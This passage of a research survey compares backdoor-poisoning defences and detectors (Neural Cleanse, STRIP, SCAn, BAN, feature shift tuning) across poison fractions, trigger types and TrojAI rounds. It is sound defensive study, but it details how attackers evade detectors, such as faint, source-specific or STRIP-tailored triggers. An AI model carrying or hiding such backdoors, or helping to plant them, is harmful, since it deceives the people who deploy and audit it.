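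Another possible reason is that LC is a clean-label attack and the target class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so a 10% poison fraction means every image in the class is poisoned. Any 500 images from the class would then give a perfect score. The same problem affects their example for ANP, where it removed 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%, because the example uses SIG, which is also a clean-label attack.

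At the other extreme, Anti-Backdoor Learning can badly damage a model that has almost no poison in its training data. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested the defence on BadNets training sets with at most ten poisoned images in *TARE*, an audit of how BackdoorBench measures the side effects of defences. Clean accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points, probably because nearly all the images the defence made the model unlearn were clean.

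Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, partly confirm the results for ANP and I-BAU. They tested 19 combinations of attack and poison fraction on CIFAR-10, with fractions from 0.3% to 5%. ANP left an ASR above 13% in only one combination. I-BAU left an ASR above 40% in four, three of them at 5%, so its failures were not confined to low fractions.

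### Why fine-tuning might need a high fraction

BackdoorBench fine-tunes models on a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. None of these images contains the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. The backdoor weakens only if other changes to the weights happen to disrupt it. If the model already classifies the clean images correctly, there is little error to correct and the weights barely change.

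Wu and colleagues use this to explain why the remaining ASR falls sharply at high poison fractions. With LC at a 5% poison fraction, the backdoored model classified 99% of the tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning hardly changed its neurons' activations. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly. Fine-tuning then changed the activations much more and weakened the backdoor.

This evidence is thin because it compares only two models under one attack, and the model trained with 10% poison had seen no clean image of the target class. That class makes up about a tenth of the tuning images, so if it accounts for the whole drop in accuracy from 99% to 92%, the model misclassified about 70% of the clean images in it. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the model to recognise the class without the trigger, which most attacks would not require.

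Clean accuracy also drops under a relabelling attack, though. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and measured clean accuracies of 93.5% at a poison fraction of 1%, 93.4% at 5% and 91.0% at 10%. The model fits clean images less well at 10%, as the explanation requires, even though half of the target class is still clean.

In *TARE*, at a poison fraction of 10%, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 runs. But only 1 of 69 attempts with fine-tuning, FP or NAD achieved this against Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool, whose triggers cover the whole image. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the BadNets model had a lower clean accuracy at 10% than the Blended and LF models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning works when the model has errors to correct.

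A second experiment in *TARE* indicates that a poor fit to clean images is at best part of the reason some backdoors are easier to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu changed one setting so that the learning rate never decreased while the backdoored model was training. Models with almost no poison then reached a clean accuracy of only 91.1%, compared with 93.7% under the normal schedule. Despite this poorer fit, the three methods removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 attempts, down from 33 of 33.

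### Tangled features at low fractions

Min and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, and linear probing, which updates only the last layer, against the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks. Both methods removed the backdoors at poison fractions of 10% and 20% but mostly failed at 1% and 0.5%. SSBA at 0.5% had a low attack success rate after fine-tuning, but its rate was only 50% beforehand.

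For the Blended attack at a poison fraction of 10%, a plot of the activations entering the last layer showed triggered images in a separate group from clean images of the target class. A new last layer can treat these groups differently. At 1%, the two were mixed together, so removing the backdoor would also require changing the earlier layers.

To test this, Min and colleagues forced the earlier layers to change by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones. The table averages the results for the four attacks at poison fractions of 1% and 0.5%.

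| What the defender tunes | Remaining ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Last layer only | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Whole network, after randomising the last layer | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Earlier layers only, with the last layer randomised and frozen | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Randomizing and freezing the last layer forces the earlier layers to produce new activations that suit it. This removed much more of the backdoor than ordinary tuning did, which is good evidence that ordinary tuning changes the earlier layers too little. It is weaker evidence that backdoors survive ordinary tuning because their features are tangled with clean ones, since a large enough change might disturb a backdoor whether or not its features are tangled.

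The two explanations are also hard to separate by varying the poison fraction. In the BadNets models that Xu, Liu and colleagues trained, the backdoor's features became much more prominent when the fraction rose from 5% to 10%, but clean accuracy also fell over that step.

The studies also disagree on the fraction at which fine-tuning starts to work. Min and colleagues found it effective against LC at 5% and Blended at 10%. Wu and colleagues found it barely affected LC at 5%, and *TARE* found it almost never removed Blended at 10%. Min and colleagues used a slightly different network, fewer tuning images and several learning rates, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement.

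### Defences that work across a wide range

Min and colleagues turned their finding into a defence called feature shift tuning. It randomises the last layer, then tunes the whole network to minimise

classification loss + α (*w* · *w*₀)

where *w*₀ holds the last layer's original weights, *w* holds its new ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is largest when the two sets of weights point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes the new layer away from the old one. The method also keeps the length of *w* fixed, because otherwise the penalty could dominate the loss.

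Across the same 19 combinations on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning left an average ASR of 0.5% and never more than 3.1%. It lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. The lowest poison fraction for most of the attacks was 0.5%, or 250 images, so the results do not cover BackdoorBench's lowest setting of 50 images. VGG19-BN has several layers in its classifier, and changing only the last one did not work, so Min and colleagues had to apply the method to the whole classifier.

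BAN, a method by Xu, Liu and colleagues, is designed to make fine-tuning change the backdoor. It first searches for the small weight changes that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored model, these weight changes tend to activate the backdoor, so the model assigns clean images to the target class. BAN then fine-tunes the model to label images correctly both with and without the weight changes. The table shows its results for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

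| Poison fraction | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 3.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings left an attack success rate of 87.8% at a poison fraction of 5%. BAN's success at 1% therefore shows that a backdoor can be removed even when fine-tuning fails. Xu, Liu and colleagues varied the fraction only for BadNets, and did not go below 1%. They chose BadNets because it is relatively weak at low fractions and, in their view, hard to remove there.

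Both of these defences repair a finished model and need some clean images, whereas the decoy-shortcut defence of Zhu and colleagues acts during training and needs none. It adds a small branch from the input to the final classifier. This branch can learn a simple trigger quickly but has trouble learning to recognise a frog. Extra terms in the training loss push the branch and the main network to learn different things, so that the main network does not learn the backdoor. After training, the defender deletes the branch.

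Zhu and colleagues tested the defense at poison fractions from 1% to 50%, and the attack success rate after the defense was close to zero in most cases. For clean-label attacks, they measured the fraction within the target class, so 50% is only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They left out SIG and LC at 1% because those attacks already do badly when 10% of the target class is poisoned.

Clean accuracy fell at both low and high poison fractions. At 1%, the backdoors from BadNets and Blended were harder to distinguish from easy clean images, and the branch learned some of what the main network needed to learn. Accuracy fell above 30% for WaNet and above 40% for Dynamic. Both attacks also add decoys, so at a poison fraction of 50%, only 30% of the images have no trigger with WaNet and 40% with Dynamic.

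On ImageNet with 1% of the images poisoned, only the largest of the three vision transformers had a backdoor to remove, and the defence cut its ASR from 97.0% to 1.3%. With 10% of the images poisoned, the defence left this model with an ASR of 0.1%.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that writes Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without a defence, the average ASR was 45.5% at a poison fraction of 1% and 97.0% at 10%. The defence, which works while the model generates code, kept the ASR below 5% even at the 10% poison fraction.

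The pattern varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that even modest poisoning made many defences much less effective, especially against complex attacks and on deeper networks. They consider consistent performance across poison fractions an unsolved problem.

### How the choice of fraction can reverse a ranking

Min and colleagues' results for LC on CIFAR-10 show how much a comparison between defenses can depend on the poison fraction. The table compares ANP with their simpler method, which freezes a randomly initialized last layer and tunes the earlier layers.

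| Poison fraction | ASR without a defence | ASR after ANP | ASR after tuning the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.0% | 4.8% | 35.7% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 4.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.5% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 22.7% |

In a test at a poison fraction of 5% or 1%, ANP would outperform the other method by a wide margin. At 0.5%, ANP barely weakens the backdoor, while the other method removes most of it. The attack was almost equally successful at all three fractions, so a weaker backdoor can't explain the reversal.

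ANP failed at a poison fraction of 0.5%, even though it had an advantage in the test. It needs a threshold for deciding which neurons to remove, and Min and colleagues chose one that gave a low ASR while preserving clean accuracy. A real defender without the trigger could not choose the threshold this way, because they could not measure ASR. The other method's results rise and then fall as the poison fraction decreases, which may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

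## Trigger size, trigger visibility and target type

A detector's result can change with the trigger even when the poison fraction stays the same. A method that reliably finds a small bright patch may miss a trigger that is large, faint or effective on only one class. How much each property matters depends on the detector's assumptions. Neural Cleanse, one of the earliest model detectors, is the clearest example.

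### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. It takes a large change to images to make a clean model classify every class as a single label, such as a speed-limit sign. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works for the target label is no larger than the trigger.

The defender needs the model and some clean images. For each label, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that together push all the images to that label. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

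changed image = (1 − *m*) × original image + *m* × Δ

The search minimises

classification loss for the chosen label + λ |*m*|

where |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values. For an opaque patch, this is simply the number of pixels. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks, and the method adjusts it so that the change still sends more than 99% of the clean images to the chosen label.

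This gives one mask size per label. The method then takes the median size and measures how far each label's mask is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Each label gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask.

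In an invented example, a model has ten labels with mask sizes of 15, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 99 pixels, and the attacker's target is the label with the 15-pixel mask. The median is 79 and the MAD is 9, so the target's index is 64 / 13.3 = 4.8. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.3. The table shows what happens if the trigger is larger, or if the attacker targets five labels with separate small triggers and the other five keep the largest masks.

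| Invented example | Mask size of each target label | Median | 1.4826 × MAD | Index of each target label | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger, one target | 15 | 79 | 13.3 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Larger trigger, one target | 60 | 79 | 13.3 | 1.4 | No |
| Small triggers, five targets | 15 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 0.7 | No |

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The researchers planted these four backdoors by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data, so the results don't show how well the method works at low poison fractions.

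An index above 2 is also weaker evidence of a backdoor than it may seem. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with such an index is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. But if mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean labels fall that far below the median by chance. A clean model with ten labels would then have roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. For a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the expected number of false alarms would be about 29. Wang and colleagues found 23 clean labels flagged alongside the real target in their model of that size.

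### Larger triggers

Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger Neural Cleanse can find by enlarging the white square on GTSRB from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%). The recovered mask grew with the trigger. When the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels (about 19% of the image), the mask was no longer unusually small and the anomaly index fell below 2.

The limit depends on how large the masks for clean labels are. The method could find triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face recognition model, but only up to 18% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, since clean labels tend to need larger masks when a model has more labels.

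The recovered mask can also be much smaller than the trigger. The mask had a size of 12 for a 16-pixel square on MNIST, but only 311 for one of the other two backdoored models, whose trigger covered 3,481 pixels. The attackers had designed that trigger to excite particular neurons, and a smaller pattern elsewhere in the image excited them too. Detection by Neural Cleanse depends on the smallest change that sets off the backdoor, which isn't always the trigger the attacker planted.

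The search may not find that smallest change. In one example from *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022), Neural Cleanse produced a trigger that altered about 27,000 pixels and worked on only 28% of images, while a better search found an 822-pixel trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. The search can also find small, effective masks for clean labels. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed "trigger" looked like an aeroplane, so the model classified images with it as "airplane".

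### Faint and image-wide triggers

A trigger can be hard to see and still have a large mask. A pattern mixed at 20% strength into every pixel of a 32×32 image has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, while an opaque 4×4 square has a mask size of 16. In the ten-label example, 205 is larger than any clean label's mask, so the faint trigger doesn't give the target label a smaller mask than the clean labels have.

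Faint triggers often go undetected, even though by the same arithmetic a small faint patch should be the easiest trigger to find (a 4×4 square at 20% strength has a mask size of only 3.2). In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which adjusts the trigger's opacity, the target label's index stayed between 0.09 and 1.76 on six datasets. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 0.81 for an imperceptible trigger on CIFAR-10, lower than the clean model's 1.32. A likely reason is that such weak patterns are hard to recover through the search. TrojAI's colour filters pose a similar problem.

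Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a baseline, sometimes modified to favour patches more strongly. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) adds a penalty for masks whose values change sharply from pixel to pixel, which favours compact shapes over scattered ones.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is designed to screen inputs to a model already in use, and it does not assume that the trigger is a small patch. It blends each incoming image with, for example, 100 random clean images and runs the model on the blends. The predictions vary with the blended-in images if the incoming image is clean, but stay on the target label if it contains a trigger that works on images from every class.

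STRIP measures this variation by entropy. If the model gives class *i* a probability *y*ᵢ, the entropy of one prediction is

−Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and 3.3 when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on clean images, for instance so that STRIP wrongly flags 1% of them.

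Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a small trigger of varying transparency, allowing a false positive rate of 0.5%. From 50% to 80% transparency, the attack always worked and STRIP detected every triggered image. At 90%, where the trigger is almost invisible, the attack success rate was 99.93% and STRIP missed 0.1% of the triggered images. STRIP also separated all the clean images from the triggered ones when the trigger was a 70% transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image.

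### Size and transparency in TrojanZoo

A broader test found that fading a trigger can noticeably weaken an attack, although the results above might suggest otherwise. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied trigger size and transparency for eight attacks in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. They trained ten models for each setting and kept the loss of clean accuracy below 3%. In their results, a transparency of 0 means an opaque trigger, although the formula in the paper implies the reverse.

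Trigger size usually had little effect. On CIFAR-10, enlarging 80%-transparent triggers from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 10% for most attacks. The exception, an attack that uses a reflection of another image as its trigger, gained more than 30%. A single opaque pixel was often enough for an attack to succeed.

Transparency mattered much more. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply above 60% transparency. The table compares BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger, with IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model together. The ImageNet tests used only ten classes.

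| Dataset | Trigger size | Transparency | ASR, BadNets | ASR, IMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 | 0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 | 80% | 72.4% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 3×3 | 0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet | 7×7 | 80% | 11.4% | 96.6% |

On ImageNet, the faded BadNets trigger hardly worked, although it had more than five times the area of the opaque one. Size and transparency also interact. Single-pixel triggers worked on CIFAR-10 when opaque, but all failed on ImageNet at 30% transparency.

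A stealthier trigger therefore makes a simple attack much less successful, but has very little effect on the success of an attacker who can optimise the trigger and control the training. Even the BadNets figures may overstate the success of an attacker who can only poison data, because Pang and colleagues normally put poisoned images into every training batch. When they mixed the same small share into the dataset at random, the ASR of BadNets fell from 72.4% to 59.3%.

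The effect of trigger size on detection depends on the detector. Pang and colleagues tested STRIP and NEO. NEO, which covers parts of an image with a block and checks whether the prediction changes, found more of the triggered images when the trigger was larger. STRIP was less sensitive to size but did somewhat worse with larger triggers. Neural Cleanse works better on smaller triggers, so enlarging a trigger to evade it may make the trigger easier for NEO to detect.

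A strong trigger can have the same mixed effect. At a 5% false positive rate, STRIP caught 99% of images with an opaque IMC trigger but only 7% of those with a BadNets trigger. IMC's trigger still works when faded, so it also works when blended with other images. But against Neural Cleanse, IMC had an average index of 1.66 and escaped detection, while BadNets had 3.08.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can remove this weakness. Pang and colleagues retrained the IMC model on correctly labelled images with very faint triggers, so that the trigger stopped working when blending faded it. With a 6×6 trigger, this lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. Larger triggers made tailored attacks more effective because the attacker had more pixels to optimise.

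The 7% for BadNets is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect results of Gao and colleagues, but the two tests used different triggers and networks. The blending may also matter, since Pang and colleagues mixed the images in equal parts, which halves the strength of the trigger.

### Four target types

Most of the attacks discussed so far send every class to one label. The table compares this with three other target types. Its last column gives the within-class fraction when 500 images (1% of CIFAR-10) are poisoned.

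| Target type | What the trigger does | Labels of the poisoned images | Within-class fraction at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Sends every class to one label | Changed to the target | 9.1% of the target class |
| All-to-all | Sends each class to the next | Changed to the next class | 1% of every class |
| Source-specific | Sends one or a few classes to one label | Changed to the target | 9.1% of the target class |
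| Clean-label | Usually sends every class to one label | Already the target, so unchanged | 10% of the target class |

The terminology varies. In their table of attacks, Wu and colleagues use "target type" only to mean whether an attack changes the labels, although the table includes a source-specific attack.

For a data detector that examines one class at a time, an all-to-all attack at 1% poisons about the same share of each class as an all-to-one attack at 0.1% does of its target class, though there are ten poisoned classes to find instead of one.

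An all-to-all trigger is a problem for Neural Cleanse because it sends only one class to each label. On CIFAR-10, that is a tenth of the images, far short of the 99% the search requires. The search therefore has to find some other change, and the mask for that change will probably be of ordinary size.

When several labels each have their own trigger, the search still finds each one, but small masks are no longer unusual, so the outlier test can miss them. Wang and colleagues could detect at most 3 target labels out of 10 on MNIST and 8 out of 43 on GTSRB. Even when the outlier test failed on GTSRB, every target label had a smaller mask than every clean label, so someone who looked at the recovered triggers could still have noticed the backdoors.

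A clean-label attack affects model detectors less, because at test time the trigger usually works on inputs from every class. Neural Cleanse can then search for the trigger as usual, provided the model learned it well enough.

### Triggers that work on one source class

Poisoning images from only one class is not enough to make a trigger source-specific. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to 200 GTSRB images from a single class, about 0.5% of the dataset, and relabelled them. The trigger worked on 99.6% of test images from that class, but it also worked on 54.6% of images across all classes, because the network had partly learned to recognise the trigger regardless of the image's class.

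To prevent this, Tang and colleagues' attack, TaCT, added correctly labelled decoys from other classes, which forced the network to combine the trigger with the features of the source class. With 2% relabelled images and only 0.1% decoys, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% decoys, the rate for other classes fell to 4.7%.

A trigger that works on only one source class defeats a search over all classes for the same reason an all-to-all attack does. If the 43 GTSRB classes were equally common, such a trigger would affect about 2.3% of the images. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 models with this kind of backdoor, and it flagged the target label in only 89 of them (6.5%). It also flagged 5.4% of the clean labels, so a flag was almost no evidence that a label was the target.

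Wang and colleagues had anticipated such attacks. They propose a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which found a backdoor with one source class on MNIST. However, this requires many more searches. GTSRB has 43 labels but 1,806 such pairs. The face recognition model has 1,283 labels and about 1.6 million pairs, and at the reported 14.6 seconds per search, checking them all would take about nine months on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could greatly reduce this time, but leave it to future work. Pairs of similar classes may also need only small masks in a clean model, which could cause false alarms.

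STRIP has trouble with source-specific triggers because blending weakens the features of the source class. A stop sign with such a trigger may no longer look enough like a stop sign to activate the trigger once it is mixed with a picture of another sign. The predictions then vary as they do for a clean image.

The number of classes affects how often STRIP blends an image with one from the source class. If it uses 100 images drawn evenly from all classes, about ten come from the source class on CIFAR-10 but only two or three on GTSRB. The table shows the false positive rates Tang and colleagues measured when each detector caught 95% of its targets, which are individual images for STRIP and SentiNet and whole classes for the others.

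| Detector | All-to-one, GTSRB | Source-specific, GTSRB | All-to-one, CIFAR-10 | Source-specific, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse did no better than random guessing on GTSRB, because a detector that guesses at random also has a 95% false positive rate when it catches 95% of its targets. STRIP's false positive rate on GTSRB was still 54.2% even when Tang and colleagues helped it by blending only with images from the source class.

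### How SCAn uses the other classes

SCAn is the detector that Tang and colleagues built in response. It assumes that an image's activations are the sum of two parts:

activations = identity of the class + variation

The identity is the same for every image in a class. The variation comes from things like lighting and viewing angle, and SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for traffic signs, because stop signs and speed-limit signs are photographed in much the same conditions.

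SCAn first estimates this shared variation from a small set of clean images. It then fits each class in the training data in two ways, as one group and as two groups with different centres. Both fits use the shared variation. The test statistic is

*J* = 2 log (likelihood with two groups / likelihood with one group)

If *J* is far higher for one class than for the others, that class probably contains a second, poisoned group. SCAn compares the classes using the median absolute deviation, which Neural Cleanse also uses to compare mask sizes.

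TaCT's poisoned images overlap with clean ones in the directions where their class varies most. The method still works on TaCT because it uses the shared variation to give more weight to directions in which images normally vary little, as SPECTRE's whitening does. A small shift in those directions can reveal a second group.

SCAn was effective even when the clean images amounted to 0.3% of the dataset. It also detected a Hello Kitty picture blended into whole images at 20% strength, and 70 clean-label poisoned images in a dataset of dogs and fish. In the TaCT tests, the hardest trigger for it was a 2×2 square in the centre of the image, but it still detected it. Small triggers can therefore be the hardest for a detector that relies on activations, although they are the easiest for Neural Cleanse.

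With clean images amounting to 1% of the dataset, SCAn began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. It also needs the poisoned images, so it can't replace Neural Cleanse for someone who has only a finished model. A version that screens inputs one at a time needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable. The main TaCT tests used poison fractions of 2% or more, so they don't show how well SCAn works when poison is much rarer. It missed some attacks in the later comparison by Qi and colleagues, which mostly used lower fractions.

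### Reporting ASR beside detection

Making a trigger smaller or fainter can make a backdoor harder to detect, but it can also stop the backdoor from working. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) reduced the relative trigger size from 0.5 to 0.05 in attacks on models that find objects named in a text prompt. One attack's success rate fell from 43% to 6%, while another's was still 75% at the smallest size. At that size, failing to detect the second attack is more serious than failing to detect the first, which rarely works.

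Triggers that don't work also lower measured detection rates directly. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for language models, looks for a mismatch between a large model and a small one that drafts its text. If the trigger fails to activate the backdoor, the large model behaves normally and there is no mismatch to detect, but the prompt still counts as a miss. This affected at most 0.3% of triggered prompts in the main experiments because the attacks almost always worked. Gao and colleagues similarly found that, in one test, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed no longer produced the target label.

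The faded BadNets trigger in TrojanZoo has an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.4%, so a detector that flags every input whose trigger works, and no others, would have a true positive rate of about 72%. If the ASR were 100%, the same true positive rate would mean the detector missed more than a quarter of successful attacks.

A very faint trigger may harm ordinary performance. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detection, added weak patterns to images instead of pasting in an opaque patch. The resulting models labelled only 40% to 60% of objects correctly. *DETOUR* attributes this to the model failing to pick up the trigger reliably, so that the false labels taught it to predict the target class too often. The low clean accuracy then reveals the attack before anyone runs a backdoor detector.

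A tester can compensate for a fainter trigger by poisoning more images until ASR returns to its earlier level. But a data detector then has more poisoned images to find, so the comparison no longer isolates visibility. Keeping the poison fraction fixed doesn't isolate it either, because the backdoor gets weaker as the trigger fades. Testers can run both versions and report the poison fraction, ASR and detection rate for each setting, so that readers can tell a hidden backdoor from one that the model never properly learned.

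## Which factors changed detection accuracy in TrojAI

TrojAI's test team recorded dozens of properties for each model it built, including the fraction of training data it had poisoned. It later used these records to identify which models detectors tended to misclassify. The poison fraction affected detection accuracy in some rounds but not in others, and accuracy did not fall steadily as the fraction decreased. The type of trigger often had a larger effect.

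NIST first looked for factors that affected detection accuracy in round 1. It examined the models' architecture, the size of the trigger and the poisoned share of the target class, which was about 10% or 50%. None of the three correlated strongly with the detectors' cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues used a more elaborate method for round 4 and later.

### How the analysis worked

Reese and colleagues normally kept a detector only if its cross-entropy was below 0.5, its ROC AUC was at least 0.85 and it had judged more than half of the models. They used only models that the research teams had not seen. They also dropped properties that never varied, were unique to each model or largely duplicated others, leaving 32 of the 60 properties in round 4.

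They then trained a decision tree for each detector. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it has fewer than 15 classes, to predict whether the detector will judge that model correctly.

Reese and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that led to it, to measure how much each property mattered. Suppose a tree predicts that the detector has an 85% chance of being right on average, but only a 70% chance for one model. The Shapley values for that model add up to −15 percentage points, perhaps −10 for its trigger type and −5 for its number of classes. They averaged the absolute values over all models and interpreted the result as an approximate shift in accuracy, counting a shift of 2% or less as no effect.

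The shifts are absolute values, so a large shift for the poison fraction doesn't show whether more poison makes detection easier or harder. For most rounds, Reese and colleagues therefore also split the models at a cut-off and report the detectors' accuracy on each side.

The trees reproduced the detectors' results well in most rounds, with F1 scores (a measure of prediction accuracy) of 95% or more. But Reese and colleagues let the trees grow to any depth and seem to have scored them partly on the data they were trained on, so some of this success may be memorisation. The trees also had few models to learn from, with about 300 in the Round 4 analysis compared with about 900 million possible combinations of properties.

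The published margins of error are too narrow as well. In round 10, for example, detectors were right in 94.05% of 4,620 judgements, with a margin of 0.68 points. That is what the standard formula gives for independent judgements:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.9405 × 0.0595 / 4,620) = 0.0068

But these judgements came from 70 detectors examining the same 66 models. If all the detectors made the same mistakes, the margin would be 5.7 points. So the number of models is a better guide to the strength of a result than the number of judgements.

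### Effect of the amount of poison

The table shows the main results on the amount of poison. In rounds 2 and 3, TrojAI's "trigger fraction" meant the poisoned share of the target class, but later rounds recorded the amount of poison in several ways.

| Round | Task | Detectors analysed | Measure of poison | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Classifying traffic signs | 14 | Trigger fraction | Average shift of 8.4%, direction unclear |
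| 7 | Labelling names in text | 16 | Trigger fraction | No effect |
| 8 | Answering questions about a text | 11 | Poisoned training examples | 88% below 3,108; 78% from there up |
| 10 | Object detection | 70 | Share of validation data with triggers | No effect |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 10 | Share of data with triggers | No effect |
| 17 | Detecting Android malware | 20 | Poison percentage | 60% below 50%; 90% from there up |
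| 19 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 3 | Poisoned examples | 62% below 15,000; 94% from there up |
| 19 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 3 | Poison percentage | No effect |
| 22 | Identifying software used to pack malware | 5 | Poisoning rate | No effect |

In round 8, detectors did worse on models trained on more poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues conclude that a higher proportion of poisoned examples makes detection harder, but their table gives only the number, which may be high simply because the dataset is large.

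Rounds 17 and 19 suggest the opposite, but on very little evidence. Only one model in round 17 had a poison percentage below 50%, so the 60% means that 12 of the 20 detectors judged that model correctly. The comparison group also seems to include clean models, which contained no poison. In round 19, seven models had fewer than 15,000 poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues had to relax their requirements to find any detectors to analyse in that round, and the trees had an F1 score of only 78%.

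The lack of an effect in round 22 is not reassuring, because the five detectors classified most models as backdoored, and a detector that does this will catch backdoors at any poisoning rate. They classified about 83% of the backdoored models correctly but only 28% of the clean ones. These detectors were the best available, but their average ROC AUC was 0.72.

### Contradictions in rounds 4 and 10

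Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about how the poison fraction affected detection in round 4. In the detailed results, they write that detection becomes harder as the trigger appears in more of the data, and suggest that a single trigger used very often is especially hard to find. But in their conclusion for the round, they list lower trigger fractions among the things that detectors struggled with.

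The 8.4% shift in round 4 shows that the poison fraction mattered to these detectors, but not which fractions made detection harder. The detailed results refer to a plot of sensitivity at each fraction, but Reese and colleagues note that such plots don't show direction either. They give no table of accuracy at low and high fractions for this round. The statement that more poison makes detection harder agrees with round 8, but that round used a different task and measure.

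Larger triggers made detection easier in round 10 according to the text, but the table shows the opposite. Detectors were right on 89% of backdoored models whose maximum trigger size was below 6% of the object, and on 78% of those with larger triggers.

The table suggests that the text is wrong, but it doesn't firmly establish that small triggers are easier to detect, because only 11 models had triggers below 6%. The published margin of error for those models is 2.2 points, but it could be as wide as 18 if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

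Results on trigger size from other rounds are mixed. In round 12, on PDF malware, a trigger was a set of altered file features. Accuracy was 92% when the trigger altered fewer than 14 features and 87% when it altered more. Trigger size had no effect in rounds 17 and 22.

### Word, phrase, local and misclassification triggers

Reese and colleagues mostly compare detection accuracy on models with one type of trigger to accuracy on all other models, including clean ones. The differences may therefore partly reflect how much better detectors are at recognizing clean models than at detecting backdoored ones. The last column below uses their published counts and accuracies to exclude the clean models.

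| Round | Trigger | Models with this trigger | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on all other models | Accuracy on other backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Type labelled "word1" | 48 | 47% | 90% | 87% |
| 7 | Local | 96 | 74% | 88% | 80% |
| 8 | Phrase | 88 | 77% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | Misclassification | 36 | 67% | 89% | 93% |

The large differences remain, except for local triggers in round 7, which were only about 6 points harder to detect than global ones, down from 14 in the original comparison. In object detection, a local trigger affects only the object that carries it, while a global one affects every object of a class. If the terms mean the same for names in a text, a local trigger changes the label of one name.

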